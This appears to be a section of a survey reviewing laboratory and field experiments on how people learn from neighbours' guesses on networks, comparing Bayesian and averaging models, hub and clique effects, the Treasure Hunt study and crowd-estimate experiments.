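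Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, corrected one of the original paper's propositions about when a Bayesian should copy a better-informed neighbour. Copying from the third round on is always right only if that neighbour also sees everything that the person's other neighbours see. Otherwise, news can reach the person and the neighbour at the same time through someone else, and a person who copies would use it a round late. The correction changes the prediction for one position in one of the three networks and does not affect the empirical results.

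Averaging guesses is also riskier than averaging exact beliefs. If nobody has more than a fixed number of links, a large population that averages exact beliefs learns the truth. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that a population in which some people follow majority guesses may not. If a fixed share of people belong to small clans, some clans consist entirely of averagers who all start with the wrong signal and never correct their guesses. This can happen without a hub. When Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated averagers on the networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time, an average of 20–25% of people got stuck on the wrong answer, and over 45% did in the worst village.

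### Groups of three, four and seven

Choi, Gale and Kariv ran the first experiments on how people aggregate information on networks, according to *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026). Groups of three played on a complete network, a star or a circle, with signals that were right two thirds of the time. In some games everyone received a signal, and in others each person received one with probability 2/3 or 1/3. A Bayesian model fitted the results well once it allowed for occasional mistakes and for people's awareness that others make mistakes.

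A survey, *Networks* (2016), cites another paper by Choi, Gale and Kariv as evidence that people are far from rational even on very small networks. Part of this disagreement is about how many errors a model can include and still count as rational. On the complete network of three, 13% of second-round guesses went against the majority of the signals, although the task required counting no higher than three.

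The same test is hard to run on larger groups. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculate that if the error-free Bayesian model for seven people took one second to compute, a version that allows for mistakes would take about 377 million years. They therefore left mistakes out of their model of how participants reason. Their individual-level estimates use only the first three rounds, because by the fourth, 58% of sessions had reached a situation that the model treats as impossible.

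Corazzini and co-authors (2012) let people in groups of four pass on exact numbers and paid them for estimating the average of everyone's signals. Chandrasekhar and colleagues report that the final estimates in that experiment showed double counting, as the averaging model predicts.

Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, studied groups of seven people on a star, a circle and a kite. In every game, exactly four of the seven signals were correct. Some participants knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many links people had, and some saw the whole network. Participants behaved differently depending on what they knew, although this knowledge would not affect someone who simply averages. The averaging model still explained more individual decisions than the Bayesian model, but each correctly predicted only about 25–30% of the beliefs that groups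 agreed on.

The best-fitting rule was a modified form of averaging in which people put more weight on their own signal when their neighbours were linked to each other. This correction is sensible because linked neighbours are likely to repeat the same information, but Grimm and Mengel found it cruder than a Bayesian's. The rule also did better than both standard models on two further networks. These participants double counted information, though less than pure averagers would.

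### Sticking with the first guess

Agranov and colleagues used larger groups, of 18 people each. They recruited 833 participants at universities in the United States and Israel, who played 410 games on seven networks. Signals were right 70% of the time. A game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. Participants earned $20 for a correct guess in a randomly chosen round and $5 for a wrong one.

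In the first round, 92% of guesses matched the private signal. In the second, people whose guess was in the majority among those they could see kept it 94–98% of the time. Both models predict that people in the minority would switch, but only 35–62% did, depending on the network. They were more likely to switch when the minority was small.

For the third round, Agranov and colleagues compared 462 decisions by people who had followed both models until then.

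| Averaging calls for | Bayes' rule calls for | Share who changed their guess |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the guess | Keeping it | 1.8% |
| Changing it | Keeping it | 5.1% |
| Keeping it | Changing it | 32.8% |
| Changing it | Changing it | 42.1% |

These participants responded more to what would sway a Bayesian than to a simple majority of their neighbours. However, a mixture of Bayesians and averagers can't explain the last row, where both types would change their guess but most participants didn't.

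This complicates the estimates from India and Mexico, which allow for only those two types, because someone who never changes their mind looks like an averager whenever a clan is stuck on a wrong answer. But stubbornness can't fully explain the villagers' behavior. They changed their guesses in 94.5% of the cases in the last row of the first table, where a stubborn person would have kept theirs.

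Distrust of other people's reasoning is one possible reason for sticking, but people also discount others' information when distrust can't explain it. In three experiments reported in *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues found that people give less weight to information others have discovered than to equally relevant information they discovered themselves. This happened even when the experimenter passed on the information perfectly and even when participants saw it themselves, so poor communication can't explain it either.

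### Groups with a hub

In the 1950s, researchers at MIT put groups of three to five people in separate cubicles and let them pass notes through slots in the walls. In the original task, each person had a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol on every card. A note could describe a whole card, so the task was closer to exchanging tagged signals than guesses. Agranov and colleagues report that star networks did best when the information only had to reach one place, and cliques did best when it needed further processing. People in central positions often performed worse when they had too much to handle.

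The 18-person networks included three with a hub linked to everybody: a star, a set of separate cliques that shared only the hub, and a "gatekeeper" network, in which the hub belonged to a clique of nine and was the only contact of the other nine people. Agranov and colleagues measured success by the net share of wrong signals that a group corrected. For example, a group with 12 right signals out of 18 and 14 right final guesses had corrected a third of its six errors. The researchers left out 48 games in which the signals were tied or people never settled on their guesses.

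Both models predict that everyone on the complete network is right from the second round on. In the experiments, groups on this network corrected about half of their errors in the second round and improved only slightly afterwards. When only 10 or 11 signals were right, they corrected about 30% of their errors in the second round. Networks with a hub did as well as the complete network in these difficult games, but they did not improve when the signals were better, and they often failed even when the great majority of people had the right signal.

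In the averaging model, groups learn badly because hubs have too much influence, but in the experiment the hub had too little. After the first round, the hub has seen everyone's guess and can count the signals, so all the others should copy it from the third round on. But only 46% of the outer players on the star and 29% of the clique members in the gatekeeper network copied the hub's second guess when it differed from their own.

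People doubted the hub far more than they should have. Hubs too were slow to give up their own signals, which might have justified not copying them, so Agranov and colleagues calculated how often a hub would have to stick with a wrong guess before the others should ignore it. On the star, copying is always best, and at the rates they observed it was also best almost everywhere else. People copied more often if they had seen the hub change its guess, which showed that the hub was paying attention.

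Agranov and colleagues ran another 60 games on the gatekeeper network with 120 students from Ohio State University, this time giving the hub no private signal and telling everyone so. The other players received the same signals as in the earlier games. Hubs whose first guess was in the minority switched to the right answer in the second round 90% of the time, up from 59%, and other players copied them more. The share of games in which everyone ended up right rose from 12% to 19%, and the share in which fewer people were right at the end than at the start fell from 22% to 9%.

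A clique can also mislead a group. In one of the other networks, nine people formed a clique, and each was linked to one of the nine outsiders. If six clique members have the wrong signal and the other 12 people have the right one, every clique member sees at least six wrong guesses out of ten, counting their own. Everyone then settles on the wrong answer, even if all are Bayesians. The clique is like the royal family that misled Bala and Goyal's farmers. As predicted, nearly all the failures on this network happened when the clique's majority was wrong or very narrow.

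Groups made up of two cliques of nine joined by one link often failed when the cliques' majorities disagreed. Bayesians could in theory resolve the disagreement, but the two linked members would have to draw conclusions from each other's refusal to switch. The linked participants did not manage this, and changing their guesses later did not make them more accurate.

Agranov and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Choi and co-authors with groups of 40, in which one network also had a royal family. Averaging explained the results much better than Bayes' rule. No group reached complete agreement on the right answer, and 25–30% of participants never gave up their first signal.

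The theory predicts large differences in speed between networks, but these experiments provide little evidence about them. Nobody in the 18-person networks was more than three links from anybody else, and accuracy hardly changed after the third round on any of them. Testing the rings and long rows on which averaging takes hundreds of rounds would require more people and longer games in which participants kept revising their guesses.

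### A treasure hunt with real conversations

In all the guessing games with yes-or-no answers, participants could pass on only their guesses. *Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015) describes a field experiment in which people could say whatever they liked. In May 2006, 789 students at a private American university had four days to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. For each question, each student received a suggested answer that had a 57.5% chance of being right. The students knew that most participants had the right suggestion. They could talk to anyone and change their answers as often as they liked. Those who got all three answers right won two cinema tickets. Whenever students logged in, they reported whom they had talked to about the game.

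Overall, 55% of the suggestions and 61.3% of the final answers were right. Among the 370 students with recorded conversations, the figures were 56.7% and 67%. On average, these students had about 26 people within two conversations of them. Someone who knew 25 suggestions and followed the majority would be right about 78% of the time, so much of the information did not reach them.

Mobius and colleagues measured how much each signal affected other people's answers. A signal from a direct conversation partner had 40% of the weight of a person's own signal, and a signal from a partner's partner had 11%. Signals from further away had no detectable effect. Full relaying therefore describes these students poorly.

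The results also depended on the choice of network. Only 28% of the conversations were between friends, and another 19% were between friends of friends. In the friendship network, a direct friend's signal had less than 10% of the weight of a person's own signal.

Mobius and colleagues tested for double counting by checking whether a signal got more weight when it could arrive by several routes. The weight on a direct partner's signal was 0.42 with no other route, 0.45 with one further route through a third person, 0.57 with two and 0.38 with three or more. It did not rise steadily, which fits tagged signals. The weight on the signal of a partner's partner rose from 0.08 with one route to 0.34 with four or more, which at first looks like double counting.

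Imperfect relaying explains both. Suppose a direct partner always passes on their own signal, any other signal they hold gets through with probability 1/4, and a signal that arrives has a weight of 0.4.

- If people recognise repeated signals, a direct partner's signal always has a weight of 0.4. A partner's partner's signal is more likely to arrive at least once if there are more routes, so its average weight rises from 0.10 with one route to 0.27 with four.
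- If people count every copy, the weight of a partner's partner's signal rises from 0.10 to 0.40. But the weight of a direct partner's signal also rises, from 0.4 with no other route to 0.7 with three.

Only the data on direct partners clearly distinguish the two models, and the weights on those partners' signals show no steady rise. Mobius and colleagues estimated a model with tagging and double counting as its two extremes. The best fit was almost exactly at the tagged extreme, and they could reject pure double counting. Signals from partners with whom someone talked more than once had about 60% more weight, which is weak evidence for double counting. That difference was only marginally significant and may reflect which conversations people remembered to report.

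Mobius and colleagues suggest two reasons their results differ from those of the laboratory studies. Students could say who had told them something, which the laboratory rules didn't allow, and they heard few enough reports to keep track of them. If so, double counting should be worst on the topics that people discuss most. The experiment can't confirm this, because it covered a single topic, which nobody had discussed before.

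### Does talking spoil a crowd's estimate?

Other experiments test whether communication makes the average of a crowd's guesses worse. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and co-authors put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate facts about geography and crime in Switzerland. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates for some questions, and neither for others. When they saw this information, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group's error did not clearly fall.

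Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) studied the same question on networks of 40 people, with 1,360 participants recruited online, who gave three estimates each. In the decentralised networks, everyone had four neighbours, and the average estimate became more accurate after communication. In the centralised networks, which were stars, the group moved towards the estimate of the person at the centre. This made the group more accurate if that person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and less accurate otherwise. Here the hub did have the influence that the averaging model predicts. Agranov and colleagues note that, unlike their own participants, people in this experiment did not see the structure of the network.

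Simple averaging can't explain the improvement in the decentralised networks. When everyone has the same number of neighbours and gives the same weight to their own estimate, all have equal influence, so the group's average never changes. The average improves only if accurate people revise their estimates less than inaccurate ones, as Becker and co-authors found.

For example, suppose the true value is 100, two people guess 100, and two guess 140, so the average is 120. If all four move halfway to the average, their estimates become 110, 110, 130 and 130, and the average is still 120. If the two accurate people move only a quarter of the way while the others still move halfway, the accurate people's estimates become 105, and the average falls to 117.5.

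When all four move halfway, the average doesn't improve, but the mean squared error of the four estimates falls from 800 to 500. Whether more people count as right depends on the margin of error. With a margin of 30, the number who are right rises from two to four, but with a margin of 5 it falls from two to zero. Lorenz and co-authors' results are bad news for someone who wants to average the students' estimates, but they don't show that the students were worse informed.

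### Costly waiting and the probability of failure

None of these experiments tests the game in which agents choose how long to listen. Participants in the guessing games could guess in one round and keep listening in the next, so they lost nothing by waiting. In the treasure hunt, only the final answer counted. Mobius and colleagues base their tagged model on Acemoglu and colleagues' work but omit the feature that agents stop participating once they know enough. The 18-person groups settled after about three rounds, but impatience can't be the reason, since there was no penalty for waiting.

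These experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether impatient people cut others off from signals, whether groups get stuck in an equilibrium where nobody listens because nobody else does, or whether public information reduces sharing. In a small first test, four people on the surveyors' network could exchange tagged signals and make one final estimate each, with a prize that shrinks every round. With the payoffs used earlier, surveyor 1 should wait for the second round only if the prize keeps more than five sixths of its value each round.

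None of these studies was designed to test (ε, η, δ)-learning either, but some of the results come close to measuring it. In the original gatekeeper games, more than half of the 18-person group ended up with the wrong answer in about six of 51 games, or 12%. If that outcome counts as failure, the true probability of failure could be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. When the hub had no signal, the group failed in about four games, or 7%. Checking a δ of 5% would take several hundred games on the same network.

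The experiments also can't show how this probability changes with population size. They cover groups of 3 to 40, but the signals, networks and rules differ between studies. In a 2015 experiment by Mueller-Frank and Neri that Agranov and colleagues cite, everyone ended up right in 70% of games on a complete network of five people, but rarely on one of 18. The smaller groups had slightly less accurate signals, so better signals can't explain their success. But unanimity is also harder to reach in a group of 18, because it has more people who might stick with a wrong guess.
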